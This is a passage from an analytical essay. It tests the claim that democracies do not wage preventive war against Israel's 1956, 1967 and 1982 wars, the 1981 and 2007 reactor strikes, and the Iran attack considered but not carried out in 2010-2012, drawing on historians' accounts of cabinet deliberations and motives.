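Levy and Gochal (2001), in *Democracy and Preventive War*, make the most careful case for calling the war preventive. In their account, the preventive motive was necessary for the war but not sufficient, because Israel would not have gone to war in the autumn of 1956 without British and French intervention. That intervention eased Israel's fears of diplomatic isolation, Egyptian air attack, and a British move against it on Jordan's behalf. Levy adds that the expectation of a second round and the shortage of arms strengthened the incentive to attack.

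In the earlier two-period illustration, a patient state that expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.2 does better to wait if its chance today is 0.6, since attacking is worth 1.09 and waiting is worth 1.135. If allies raise today's chance to 0.8, attacking is worth 1.47, and the state attacks. The state fears the same decline in both cases, but the allies make it possible to act on that fear.

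This fits the timing of the war, which the arms deal alone does not explain. The window that Ben-Gurion estimated at six to eight months from October 1955 closed between April and June 1956, before Israel attacked.

Israel may have had more time than he thought. Laron (2009), in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, found in Czechoslovak and Soviet reports that the Egyptian army was having serious difficulty absorbing the weapons. Declassified assessments also show that Israeli military intelligence still considered the Egyptian army no match for Israel's after the deal. Golani adds that when Israel attacked, Egypt had received only a small part of the Czech arms and its forces in the Sinai had not yet put them into operation.

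Laron's evidence fairly convincingly rules out preemption, the explanation that Israel struck because it believed an Egyptian attack was close. So does the fact that Egypt had thinned out its Sinai forces to meet a possible British and French landing. The evidence does less damage to the preventive explanation, because a state that fights now to avoid fighting later must think it can win now, and would therefore be expected to judge its enemy still inferior. Evidence that Israeli leaders expected Egypt to *stay* inferior would refute the preventive explanation. The intelligence assessments suggest that they did, while the arsenal comparison of September 1956 suggests that they did not, because it counted weapons and not the ability to use them. Ben-Gurion could have believed his analysts about the present and still worried about 1958.

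A more serious challenge is that some of these men wanted a war anyway. In Golani's account, Dayan was pressing for one before the arms deal existed, and tried to bring it on by making Israel's reprisals harsher. His reasoning was partly preventive, because he feared that Israel's deterrence was fading. But he also wanted a favourable peace treaty that would widen Israel's borders and ease its water shortage, which were gains rather than protection against decline. Ben-Gurion's proposals at Sèvres sought similar gains.

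Laron (2015), in *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign*, attributes the decision to causes inside Israel. Mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 had produced a severe economic crisis. Laron argues that this crisis gave rise to a "war coalition" of Ben-Gurion, the bosses of the ruling party Mapai, and the army, who had different interests but each saw war with an Arab neighbour as a way to advance them. He points out that external threats didn't force Israel to attack, because it could have adopted a defensive posture.

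That last point is right, though it is true of every preventive war. The coalition also doesn't easily explain why Israel waited a year. Laron says it formed between 1953 and 1956, so most of it should have been in place when Israel shelved Operation Omer. Sharett's departure may have completed it. If Laron is even half right, domestic politics pushed Israel toward preventive war, whereas Schweller argues that domestic politics restrain democracies from it.

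An older view holds that border violence caused the war and that the arms deal was secondary. Israel's leaders justified the war at the time by citing the "mini-war" they said Arab rulers had waged for eight years. *Israel's way to the 1956 war* (1996) attributes versions of this view to the historians Benny Morris, Nadav Safran, Mordechai Bar-On and Michael Oren, who see a cycle of raids and reprisals that ended in war in October 1956. The article says Israeli doctrine distinguishes "day-to-day security", which covers border incidents, from "basic security", which concerns all-out war. In the older view, the danger of all-out war grew out of the border incidents.

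Israel had answered raids with raids for years, and stopping infiltration from Gaza did not require destroying Egypt's air force or toppling its government. The raids did much to anger the public, but Fuerst concludes that the blockade, the raids and Egyptian propaganda played at best a secondary role. After Sèvres, Peres wrote in his diary of a decision to defend Israel "before our enemy rose up to slay us". Ben-Gurion wrote in his own diary of a unique chance not to stand alone against Nasser "while he becomes stronger".

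The evidence narrowly supports calling the war preventive in Levy's sense, with the feared power shift as its primary cause. The fear is well documented in private sources from the first weeks after the deal, but the desire for territory and for Nasser's removal is documented too. Menachem Begin, who led the nationalist opposition party Herut in 1956, later described it as a war of choice. Someone who gives more weight than Levy does to Dayan's and Ben-Gurion's ambitions could reasonably call it an opportunistic war with a preventive element, but would then have to describe Germany's war in 1914 the same way.

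### Ministers, voters and secrecy

The Israeli public did not learn about the war in time to oppose it. The army massed troops as if to attack Jordan, partly to mislead Israelis, and the government first presented the landing as a reprisal. Even the general in charge of the southern front did not know the details of the agreement with Britain and France. The public did not debate this particular war, so Schweller can argue that the restraint he describes had no chance to operate.

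Israelis had, however, publicly debated preventive war in general a year earlier. JTA's *Centrist Leader Does Not Rule Out Preventive War by Israel* reports that Herut had called for one soon after the arms deal. Then Peretz Bernstein, who led the centrist General Zionists, wrote in a newspaper that Israel could not exclude the idea, since losing a war would mean the destruction of the state and its people. Reiter reads Bernstein as arguing for preventive war, which is a little stronger than what JTA reported. He also notes that most calls for action in the Knesset that October were for more arms, not an immediate attack. Still, respectable politicians openly discussed preventive war and gave reasons for it, which is hard to reconcile with a citizenry that finds the idea repulsive.

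The public did not object afterwards either. Ben-Gurion informed more opposition leaders once the cabinet had voted, and every party except the Communists supported the war. Reiter, who defends the theory that elected leaders start wars they expect to win, argues that Ben-Gurion kept the plan secret to preserve surprise and the diplomatic ruse, and that the secrecy doesn't show he feared his voters. That seems right, given public opinion at the time. An open debate might therefore not have stopped the war, but it would have exposed the arrangement with Britain and France, without which Ben-Gurion would probably not have fought.

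According to Reiter, Ben-Gurion saw a preventive war as a way to reduce Israeli casualties, because Israel could destroy the Egyptian bombers on the ground before they reached its cities. Concern for citizens' lives, which Schweller expects to make a democracy wait, can also favour striking first in a small country within easy range of enemy aircraft, at least once another country has offered to deal with the bombers.

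The only restraint came from a few ministers meeting in private. It may have delayed the war by a year, but it ended when the prime minister changed who took part in those meetings and brought in the other ministers late. This was accountability of a kind, since a cabinet majority could in principle have voted no on 28 October, but by then refusal would have meant breaking an agreement with Israel's only important arms supplier.

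### What the case does to the claim

The fighting was well above the threshold for a war, and the standard data sets count it as a war that Israel started and won. It is therefore harder to dismiss as a counterexample than an air strike on a reactor would be. If the war was preventive, the claim that democracies never wage preventive war is false.

Schweller's exception for weak targets does not cover Egypt, which was Israel's most formidable enemy and, by Israel's own count, had more and better weapons. Leaders decide based on the strength they perceive, and Ben-Gurion would not attack Egypt without two great powers beside him. His caution makes little sense if he thought Egypt was weak. Egypt's loss of the whole Sinai in about a week could suggest that it had been weak all along, but Israel had to judge Egypt's strength before the war.

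Within the region, the 1956 campaign was fairly close to an attack on a challenger of comparable strength. It does not bear on the claim about great powers, because Israel was not one.

Israel's two partners, Britain and France, were democracies and were, or still thought of themselves as, great powers. Eden was determined, in Golani's paraphrase, not to let another Hitler grow dangerously powerful, which is preventive reasoning of a sort. But Britain and France also wanted to recover the canal and put down a rebellion, and Egypt did not rival either of them in strength. Their part in the war therefore does not refute the claim about democratic great powers, though it weakens the picture of such states as only accommodating, allying and rearming. Eden met resistance within his own party and among his ministers, and he responded by concealing the plot and ordering the British copy of the protocol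 destroyed.

The Sinai case provides evidence both for and against the probabilistic claim. An elected government that feared a power shift attacked, but it had held back at least twice before despite the same fear, partly because ministers opposed an attack. A data set that records only wars will include the attack of October 1956 but omit the previous winter's decisions not to attack.

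## The wars of 1967 and 1982

In August 1982 Prime Minister Menachem Begin told Israel's National Defense College that Israel had fought three of its wars by choice: the Sinai Campaign of 1956, the Six-Day War of 1967 and the invasion of Lebanon, which his government had launched two months earlier. Including 1967 was unusual, because people generally cite that war as the model of preemption, a first strike on an enemy who is about to attack. Begin said that Egypt's troop concentrations "do not prove that Nasser was really about to attack us," as quoted by Quotewise.

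A government can fight a war of choice for reasons other than prevention, such as to gain land, end a blockade, or get rid of an enemy it is tired of guarding against. All of these motives appear in the wars of 1967 and 1982, which makes both harder to classify than the attack of 1956.

### The wait in May 1967

The crisis began with false Soviet reports that Israel was about to attack Syria. Nasser asked the United Nations to withdraw the force it had kept in the Sinai since the 1956 war, and sent 50,000 to 80,000 troops there within a week. On 22 May he closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Jordan signed a military pact with Egypt on 30 May and Iraq did so on 4 June, according to the Center for Israel Education's account of the Israeli case. Nasser also spoke publicly of wanting to wipe Israel off the map. The usual reading of the war as preemptive rests on these events.

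The Israeli cabinet nevertheless waited. On 23 May it postponed military action and sent the foreign minister, Abba Eban, to Washington, London and Paris. The historian Avner Cohen, in the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* (2017), describes how Egyptian jets flew over Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona on 26 May, for the second time in ten days, while ministers were meeting. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, then told the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that Israel had intercepted a message about coordinating fighters and bombers. Another general thought that at least forty aircraft might attack Dimona that night. A few hours later Eshkol still told a parliamentary committee that Israel could not use force until it had exhausted diplomacy.

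The fear probably had a basis. Cohen concludes from Egyptian memoirs and interviews that Egypt planned an air attack on Israeli bases, and probably on Dimona, for the morning of 27 May. Nasser cancelled it at the last moment after American and Soviet warnings. Egypt's records remain closed, so the evidence is incomplete.

Rabin pressed the cabinet on 27 May to act, warning that "any delay will cause us to pay a much higher price", according to Yated Ne'eman. The next day the government agreed to give American-led diplomacy more time. Eshkol later said he would have urged his ministers to fight if he had not received messages from President Lyndon Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk. The United States, an ally on which Israel depended, therefore supplied much of the restraint that Schweller expects from voters and legislators.

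Israel held back when an Egyptian attack was probably closest. It struck nine days after the date of Egypt's cancelled raid, by which time the danger seems to have eased. Kurtulus (2007) points out in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* that Egyptian troop movements had practically stopped and that Egypt's best armoured division had taken up defensive positions. Nasser was about to send his vice-president to Washington. Israel sent 30,000 reservists home, though this may have been a ruse. However, Israeli leaders didn't know what Nasser had cancelled, and some of their fear in June may have carried over from late May.

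### The generals' case against delay

On 1 June Eshkol formed a government of national unity. Begin joined it, and Moshe Dayan took over the Defence Ministry from Eshkol. As in 1956, a cabinet that had declined to attack agreed to do so after its membership changed without an election.

The historian Ami Gluska writes that ministers met the general staff the following morning, while the decision to wait was still in force. The generals wanted the ministers to reverse it. Ginsburg, in *Revealed, the war before the Six Day War*, quotes Rabin as saying that Israel might "lose many of our advantages" and that "a military and diplomatic noose" was tightening around it. Rabin thought that the longer Israel waited, the likelier Jordan, Iraq and Syria were to join an Egyptian offensive. Ariel Sharon, then a divisional commander, complained that Israel's hesitation had already made the Arab states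 lose their fear of it.

General Mattityahu Peled, the army's quartermaster general, made the most plainly preventive argument. He said that Nasser had sent an unready army to the border, that it was now fortifying and growing stronger, and that Israel's economy was weakening. He demanded to know what the government was waiting for.

Eshkol replied that everything the army had to fight with came from the "running around" among foreign governments that Sharon despised. Israel would need to rearm even after a victory, and he wanted to wait a few more days to keep the sympathy of whoever would supply it. His objection, like Ben-Gurion's in 1955, concerned allies and weapons, and he did not say that striking first would be wrong.

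These arguments resemble the logic of preventive war, but they concern very short periods. In 1955 Ben-Gurion had worried about what Egypt could do once it had absorbed a large new arsenal, whereas Peled worried about trenches dug that week and how long Israel could keep its reservists away from their jobs. A government can have these worries and also expect an attack, so the minutes do not rule out preemption. But they show that officers gave reasons for war that would have applied even if Egypt did not intend to attack.

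Over a longer period, power may have been shifting in Israel's favour. Cohen reports that Israeli scientists assembled the country's first crude nuclear devices during the crisis. A state about to become a nuclear power has some reason to put off a war, and it was Nasser who had threatened preventive war in 1960 to stop Israel from getting the bomb. But Israeli leaders don't seem to have taken much comfort from the devices. Dayan reportedly told an official who briefed him on them that the capability was "not for now, maybe for the next round". The loss of deterrence that Sharon feared could also have outlasted the crisis, since Arab governments might have drawn lasting conclusions if Israel had not responded.

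The cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and Begin recalled the vote as unanimous. Dayan drafted the decision, which stated that the Egyptian, Syrian and Jordanian armies had deployed for a multi-front attack that threatened Israel's existence. The stated aims of the strike were to free Israel from encirclement and prevent an assault. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed 304 of Egypt's 419 warplanes on the ground.

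### Classifying the Six-Day War

Kurtulus argues that a war can be preemptive only if the two sides are in an acute crisis with their forces on high alert, have roughly equal offensive strength, and both have offensive weapons that a first strike could destroy. He finds that the two sides' offensive strength was roughly equal in 1967, but thinks that the crisis had lost its urgency and that Israel's aircraft, unlike Egypt's, were safe in concrete shelters. He tentatively concludes that the war was not preemptive. He thinks it may have been preventive, because several Israeli leaders feared a long-term collapse of deterrence.

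Kurtulus's conditions describe the actual situation, but motive depends on what leaders believed. He would call a war begun from a mistaken fear of attack "unintentional". For a test of Schweller's claim, a government that sincerely but wrongly expects an attack has still not chosen a preventive war. The condition about weapons also seems too strict, since Israel could have feared for its cities or for Dimona even with its aircraft sheltered under concrete.

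What the participants believed about Egypt is better evidence, and much of it weighs against calling the war preemptive. Rabin told *Le Monde* in 1968 that he did not think Nasser had wanted war, and that the two divisions Egypt first sent into the Sinai were too few for an offensive. Orient XXI's *How the Israeli Generals Prepared The Conquest Long Before 1967* recounts that, five years after the war, several Israeli generals publicly rejected the claim that Israel's existence had been threatened. These men were speaking after a victory and may have wanted to seem to have been confident all along. But a few days before the attack, the army's chief spokesman, Chaim Herzog, had also doubted that Egyptian aircraft could get through Israel's air defences at all.

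Israel's confidence makes it possible to read the war as opportunistic. CounterPunch's *Was Israel Under Existential Threat in June 1967?* (2017) argues that the generals saw how weak their enemies were and pushed the cabinet to take advantage. According to E-International Relations, the historian Roland Popp also thinks Israel's leaders saw the blockade as an opportunity to change the status quo. Reiter, by contrast, calls the war preemptive because fear rather than greed drove it. But fear alone doesn't make a war preemptive, since a government that fights a preventive war is also afraid.

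A simpler explanation is that Israel went to war because Nasser closed the straits, which Israel had long said it would treat as an act of war. On this view, Israel was responding to something Egypt had already done and needed no forecast of Egyptian strength or intentions to justify fighting.

Prevention was probably one motive for the Six-Day War, especially among the generals. But the war probably wasn't preventive in Levy's sense, which requires fear of a power shift to be the primary cause, so it can't refute the claim that democracies never start preventive wars. Whether the war was preemptive is also disputed, and researchers who code it that way in a data set are assuming an answer to that dispute.

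The relative strength of the two sides is also uncertain. On paper, Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq had 810 warplanes to Israel's 350 and 2,200 tanks to its 800. In a memorandum that Kurtulus cites, the CIA counted only operational fighters and put Israel slightly ahead, 256 to 222. If Israel's leaders shared the CIA's view, going to war took less daring than the first figures suggest.

### What Israel wanted to prevent in Lebanon

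In 1982 no Arab army was massing on Israel's border. Israel's target was the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which ran its own armed forces in southern Lebanon and had shelled northern Israel in July 1981. An American envoy, Philip Habib, then arranged a ceasefire. Davis (1987) reports in *40Km into Lebanon* that it held for the rest of 1981 and that an American officer observing the border thought the PLO was "bending over backwards" to keep it.

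The Israeli government prepared for war during this calm. Ariel Sharon became defence minister in August 1981 and, in Davis's account, soon began planning to destroy the PLO militarily. By January 1982 he had three plans of different scale. The press described an ambitious "Sharon Plan" to drive the PLO out of Lebanon and into Jordan, where it might overthrow King Hussein and give the Palestinians a state outside the West Bank.

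The rockets endangered the towns of Galilee, but two other developments made Begin and Sharon's concern more urgent. Unrest was growing in the occupied West Bank, which they blamed on the PLO. The PLO was also winning diplomatic recognition in Europe, and two former American presidents, Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford, had said that the United States would eventually have to deal with it.

Israel had a preventive motive in 1982, since the government feared where the PLO was heading as well as what it was already doing. But the PLO was growing mainly in political standing. It had no prospect of matching the Israeli army, and Levy's concept concerns shifts in military power. The war better fits the other motive Powell describes, in which a state tries to eliminate a threat so that it no longer has to guard against it.

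### From the border to Beirut

On 3 June 1982 Palestinian gunmen shot and badly wounded Israel's ambassador in London, Shlomo Argov. They belonged to the group led by Abu Nidal, an enemy of the PLO's leadership. Israel nonetheless bombed PLO targets in Lebanon the next day, and the PLO answered with rockets. On 6 June, according to the Begin Center's *Peace for Galilee Operation*, the cabinet decided to invade. The stated aim was to push the PLO out of rocket and artillery range of Israel's northern settlements, a distance JTA gives as about 25 miles. The ministers also resolved not to attack Syrian forces in Lebanon unless the Syrians attacked first.

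The army went much further. It fought the Syrians, reached Beirut within about a week and besieged the PLO there until its fighters left in August. JTA reported that critics accused Sharon of ordering the heavy bombardment of 11 and 12 August without consulting the government. The Labor leader, Shimon Peres, told Begin there had been no need to go beyond the original aims.

Historians disagree about whether Sharon misled Begin or whether Begin had been moving toward such a war since he took office in 1977. The answer matters for Schweller's explanation. If Sharon deceived the cabinet, the ministers who were supposed to consent to the war had approved only a border operation, not the siege that followed. If Begin knew, he still described to ministers and the public a smaller war than he was prepared to fight. Begin insisted to the Knesset in June 1983 that the cabinet's only purpose had been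 the safety of Galilee's residents.

### Begin's defence and the protest

By August 1982 many Israelis were objecting that the war in Lebanon, unlike earlier wars, had not been forced on them. Begin answered that objection in a speech. He accepted that the PLO had not threatened Israel's existence, but argued that a nation has no moral duty to wait until its back is to the sea. As an example, he said France could have stopped Hitler in the Rhineland in March 1936 and prevented the world war that followed. He added that Israel had lost far more lives in its wars of "no alternative" than in its wars of choice.

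The speech is unusually good evidence about the moral resistance in Schweller's theory. An elected prime minister openly defended the principle of fighting early and expected the lower death toll to appeal to his audience. But he was arguing against a widespread belief that a war is legitimate only when the country has no choice, so something like the resistance Schweller describes did exist in Israel.

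The speech is weaker evidence about what happened in 1967. Begin is a valuable witness because he sat in the cabinet that voted for that war, but fifteen years later he had a controversial invasion to justify and an interest in comparing it to a more respected war. He also called the 1967 attack "a war of self-defence in the noblest sense of the term", so he was not admitting to aggression.

The protest grew as the war expanded. Colonel Eli Geva gave up command of his armoured brigade rather than lead it into west Beirut. In September, Lebanese Christian militiamen allied with Israel massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, in a part of the city under Israeli control. A huge crowd gathered in Tel Aviv to demand an inquiry. The inquiry that followed, the Kahan Commission, held Sharon responsible for ignoring the risk of a massacre, and he lost the Defence Ministry in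 February 1983.

Israelis were reacting to the deaths of their soldiers, the change of aims and the massacre. Evidence of a large protest against the original plan for a 25-mile operation is hard to find, and Peres, in his complaint, assumed that the plan had been acceptable. The public therefore punished a leader afterward but did not prevent the war. Schweller could reply that fear of such punishment deters later governments, but Begin and Sharon evidently did not fear it enough in June to hold back.

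Begin told American donors that the invasion had strengthened deterrence and ensured peace for the foreseeable future, according to JTA. Israeli troops stayed in southern Lebanon until 2000, and Hezbollah, which developed while fighting them, became a more formidable enemy than the PLO had been there. This is close to the outcome Silverstone warns about, in which a successful attack produces a worse opponent.

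The Lebanon war is a weaker test of Schweller's claim than the Sinai Campaign, and probably weaker than the Six-Day War. The Correlates of War project lists a war in Lebanon in 1982, but it is between Israel and Syria, and fear of Syria's growing power was not the main reason for the invasion. The organisation Israel meant to destroy was not a state and was far weaker than Israel, so the attack also falls within Schweller's exception for weak opponents. The case is more useful as evidence about consent, because a cabinet that votes for a limited war may have little control over the war that follows.

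## The reactor strikes of 1981 and 2007, and the attack on Iran not made in 2010 to 2012

In 1981 Begin's government bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel destroyed another reactor in 2007, at Al Kibar in Syria. From 2010 to 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, favoured an attack on Iran's nuclear facilities but did not carry one out. Each time, Israeli leaders feared that an enemy would get its first nuclear weapon and proposed to prevent this with an air strike, so the preventive motive is clearer than in the wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982. It is harder to decide whether a raid that kills a few dozen people can count as evidence against a claim about wars.

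### Osirak, June 1981

Before the 1981 strike, Israel tried other means. In *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Peter Ford lists seven years of diplomatic appeals, most of them to France. In April 1979 unidentified men blew up the reactor's core at a French plant three days before it was due to leave for Iraq. Time's *Attack* reports that the damage delayed delivery by two years and that the French suspected the Mossad.

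By the autumn of 1980 an intelligence report had suggested that Iraq might start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. American estimates ran from two to ten years, and Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said ten. Even by the shortest estimate, Iraq did not yet have a bomb to use, so the raid was preventive. The Israeli government explained the raid, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), by saying that Iraq had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs and that their target "would be Israel".

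Three members of the ministerial defence committee, including the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, opposed a raid because they thought it would damage relations with the United States. According to The Jerusalem Post, the heads of the Mossad and of military intelligence also opposed it. Begin went ahead with the support of Ariel Sharon and Yitzhak Shamir. In October 1980, after learning that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, he asked the full cabinet for a decision in principle. Al Arabiya's *Prime Minister Netanyahu can't fly solo in Israel to attack Iran* mentions a single holdout, while another account puts the vote at ten to six. The figures may refer to different votes.

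After October, Begin kept control of the operation himself. On 7 June 1981 he summoned his ministers to his house. Kroeger (1981) reports in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* that most of them learned only then that the aircraft were on their way. The public did not learn of the attack for almost another day. Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, had known about the plan since December. In *First word*, Begin's aide Yehuda Avner quotes a secret letter in which Peres asked Begin "to desist from this thing". Peres warned that the attack could become a catalyst for the disaster it was meant to prevent, and that Israel would be "like a tree in the desert". But Peres had no vote on the attack, and he could not tell anyone who had one without endangering the pilots.

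Eight F-16s dropped sixteen one-ton bombs on the reactor in under two minutes. Israel said no more than three people had died. The Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981* lists eleven deaths, those of ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* recounts that American diplomats in the region feared Arab retaliation and a repeat of 1967. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that he believed "Armageddon is near." The danger faded quickly. Iraq had no border with Israel and had been fighting Iran since the previous September, which probably explains most of its restraint. The United States suspended a delivery of F-16s and voted to condemn Israel at the United Nations, but the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* reports that Secretary of State Alexander Haig soon proposed to "draw the line on punishment."

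The Carter administration had pressed Begin for restraint as late as December 1980, but Reagan's officials did not resume the discussion. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, told Washington in a cable published by the National Security Archive (1981) that the lapse "may have contributed to the unfortunate decision". Begin may have taken American silence for consent. Carter's pressure does not fully explain why Begin waited, though, because the raid was first set for November 1980, while Carter was still president, and Begin called it off because of the fighting between Iraq and Iran.

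### An election three weeks later

Israelis voted on 30 June, and many people at home and abroad suspected that Begin had bombed the reactor to win. Ford argues that domestic political pressure was the "primary impetus" for the strike. The timing weakens this as an explanation of the decision itself, because the cabinet had approved the raid eight months earlier and Begin had already set several dates for it. The polls also give the argument little support. Ford says Begin was trailing Peres in May, but Time reported a poll from before the raid in which Begin's party, 30 points behind in January, led by 38% to 33%.

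Ford also notes that Begin believed Peres would not order the strike if he won the election, which is a more convincing link between the vote and the timing. Begin was afraid of leaving the danger to a successor who would do nothing, so the approaching election gave him a reason to act sooner. Levy's point about short time horizons would suggest the opposite.

Israelis were proud of the raid, although Time found less spontaneous celebration than after the commando rescue at Entebbe in 1976. A café owner in Jerusalem thought the raid "had to be done" but worried that Israel was isolating itself. Critics mostly talked about the raid's effect on Israel's friends, as Yadin had.

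### Al Kibar, September 2007

In March 2007 Mossad agents copied files from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief while he was away from his house in Vienna. The files included photographs, taken inside a building in the Syrian desert, of a plutonium reactor much like one in North Korea. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky 2012) reconstructs what followed from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. Ehud Olmert, the prime minister, wanted to destroy the reactor before it started up, because bombing a working reactor could contaminate the Euphrates.

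He asked President George W. Bush to do it. American intelligence agencies agreed that the building was a reactor, but had only "low confidence" that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for extracting the plutonium. After the intelligence failure over Iraq, Bush thought he could not justify an attack on that basis, and proposed an ultimatum and international inspection. Bass records that Vice-President Dick Cheney favoured a strike, while the secretaries of defence and state and the national security adviser opposed one.

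Eliot Cohen, then a senior adviser at the State Department, told Makovsky that many officials thought Americans "would have no patience" for a third war in the Middle East. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that leaders held back because of what voters would tolerate. Schweller's exception for weak opponents would suggest little restraint here, since the United States was a great power considering an attack on a much weaker state. But Cohen added that the officials themselves disliked the prospect of another war, so it is hard to say how much the public's mood added to their restraint.

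Bush never told Olmert not to attack, and Olmert took this as permission. He consulted Israel's former prime ministers one at a time, including Netanyahu, then his main rival. The security cabinet, the ministers who must approve any major action that could lead to war, met about six times in five weeks. Every member signed a secrecy pledge.

Barak, who had become defence minister in June, argued for delay so that the army could prepare for Syrian retaliation. Olmert suspected that Barak was waiting for an official inquiry into the 2006 Lebanon war to bring down the government so that he could lead the operation himself. In *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor*, Barak (2022) says that when Olmert first told him about the reactor in April, he immediately answered, "We must destroy it." The two men therefore disagreed about when to attack and perhaps about who should get the credit. The Hudson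 Institute's *Red Light, Green Light* says that an Israeli prime minister, unlike an American president, has to win over key colleagues before an attack, as Olmert did.

On 5 September the security cabinet voted for the strike. Only Avi Dichter, the public security minister, did not vote for it. Makovsky says Dichter abstained, whereas Ynet says he voted against it and had trouble explaining why. That night eight aircraft dropped seventeen tons of explosives on the reactor. Makovsky puts the number of workers killed at between ten and about three dozen. An Israeli television report, relayed in The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*, gave a higher figure of dozens of Syrians and ten North Koreans.

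Israeli planners had worked out how to avoid a war. Psychologists who had studied the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, for the army thought he might not retaliate if he could pretend that nothing much had happened. Israel therefore chose a small strike, claimed no credit, and asked Egypt and Jordan to keep quiet. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off some Israeli planes, and did not retaliate. Israel first acknowledged the operation a decade later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *After a decade Israel admits*. Israeli voters could not have stopped the attack in 2007 or properly held anyone to account for it afterwards.

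### Whether a raid counts

Neither raid counts as a preventive war under the wording of Schweller's claim. He wrote about wars, and the two raids together killed far fewer than 1,000 people. Silverstone likewise calls the Osirak raid a preventive strike.

The opposing argument is that the theory concerns what leaders do when they fear a rival's growth, and that the motive for these raids was more purely preventive than the motive for most wars called preventive. In these raids, Israel was not trying to take territory from Iraq or Syria or to overthrow either government. So even if the raids don't contradict Schweller's claim about wars, they are not among the responses his model expects from a democracy.

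Schweller's defenders can answer that the raids fit his theory, because voters object to the deaths and expense of war, and a raid involves little of either. Israel lost no aircraft and no pilots in either attack.

This answer is fair up to a point, but it concedes a good deal. Like the exception for weak opponents, it drops the moral part of Schweller's explanation. The people in the reactor buildings died because of a forecast, and hardly any Israelis seem to have objected for that reason. The answer also assumes that leaders knew the raid would do Israel little harm, despite the danger of escalation that Levy describes. If they expected retaliation and attacked anyway, they accepted a risk of preventive war.

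There is direct evidence that Israel's ministers knew a war might follow when they voted to strike the Syrian reactor in 2007, though they thought it unlikely. Olmert and Barak amended the cabinet's resolution by hand so that it explicitly mentioned the potential for war. The army had a contingency plan, and the underground command room where Olmert followed the attack was to serve as his bunker if Syria responded.

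The evidence for 1981 is thinner. The ministers' recorded objections concern the United States more than Iraq. But Peres had warned Begin of disaster, and The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports from declassified documents that American officials had worried for months that an Israeli attack on Osirak could provoke a wider war. The chief of staff told the pilots that if they failed, Israel might be destroyed. A government that believed this would have accepted a considerable risk of war with Iraq.

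The absence of war after both raids is weak evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose, for illustration, that each raid had a one in five chance of starting a war. The chance that neither would start one is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A government could take that risk twice and, more often than not, never appear in a data set of preventive wars.

A defender of Schweller might say that voters will accept a small risk of war, especially when their leaders have worked hard to reduce it. That is plausible, but it changes the claim to say that democracies carry out preventive attacks that seem likely to do them little harm and avoid those that seem likely to do them more. The factors Levy lists as important in deciding on a preventive strike are much the same for any government: how likely and how damaging retaliation would be, whether the strike would destroy the capability, and how soon the enemy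 could rebuild. On all of these counts, Iran was a worse target than the reactors struck in 1981 and 2007.

### The order of 2010

In 2010, Netanyahu told the army to go to "P-plus", the level of readiness for an imminent attack. He gave the order rather casually to Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, and Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, at the end of a meeting of seven senior ministers, after a discussion of something else. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel leaders ordered preparedness for Iran strike in 2010* (2012) describes the Israeli television investigation that revealed the order.

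Both men objected. According to Naharnet, Dagan said that only the security cabinet of about fifteen members could decide to start a war. Dawn, citing The New York Times, reports that the two chiefs called the order "illegal" and likened it to "stealing a war". They saw it as a way to bypass the ministers who had not been in the room.

Ashkenazi also warned that the alert itself could lead to war, because Israel's enemies would notice it and might respond, according to *Israeli PM was ready to attack Iran nuclear program* in Maclean's. He considered an attack "a strategic mistake" in any case, according to *How Israel's military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran* in The Conversation.

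Barak remembered the exchange differently. In The Forward's *Israeli Army Resisted March to Iran War*, he says Ashkenazi told him the army could not carry out a successful strike. He also maintained that raising the alert "did not necessarily mean war". In his version, the obstacle was the army's lack of preparation. This is more flattering to him than the charge that he and Netanyahu had tried to bypass the cabinet, though both may be true. Netanyahu and Barak dropped the order.

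### The eight ministers

The plan later came before an inner group of eight ministers. What happened there is known mainly from recorded interviews Barak gave for a book. Ynet's *Barak* reports that he tried to stop a television channel from broadcasting the recordings, and that he said others had blocked an attack three times between 2010 and 2012.

Barak, Netanyahu and the foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, were in favour. Dan Meridor, Eli Yishai and Benny Begin, the son of the prime minister who had bombed Osirak, were against, as were senior defence and intelligence officials. Netanyahu had assured Barak that the other two ministers, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, supported the attack, but in The Jerusalem Post's *Ehud Barak*, Barak recalls watching them "melting" as the meeting went on. Their votes would have given the attack a majority of five to three. Without them, VINnews quotes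 Barak as saying, "we didn't have the legitimacy" to take the plan to the full cabinet.

Barak said another opportunity came in 2012. He argued publicly for prevention that July, telling Israel's National Security College that dealing with a nuclear-armed Iran would be far more dangerous and "far more costly in human lives" than preventing one. The Conversation says the military and intelligence services were still holding Netanyahu back that autumn. It quotes a leaked assessment that Iran was not then doing the work "necessary to produce weapons".

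Israel had good practical reasons to hesitate. One important Iranian site lay deep underground near Qom, so an attack was more likely to fail than the one on Al Kibar. In September 2012, Makovsky reported fears of civilian deaths and prolonged retaliation. Some Israeli officials also worried that a strike would help Iran justify building a bomb. And Iran could hardly pretend that nothing had happened, as Assad did after the 2007 strike, because people had been arguing publicly about an attack on Iran for years.

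### Who held Netanyahu back

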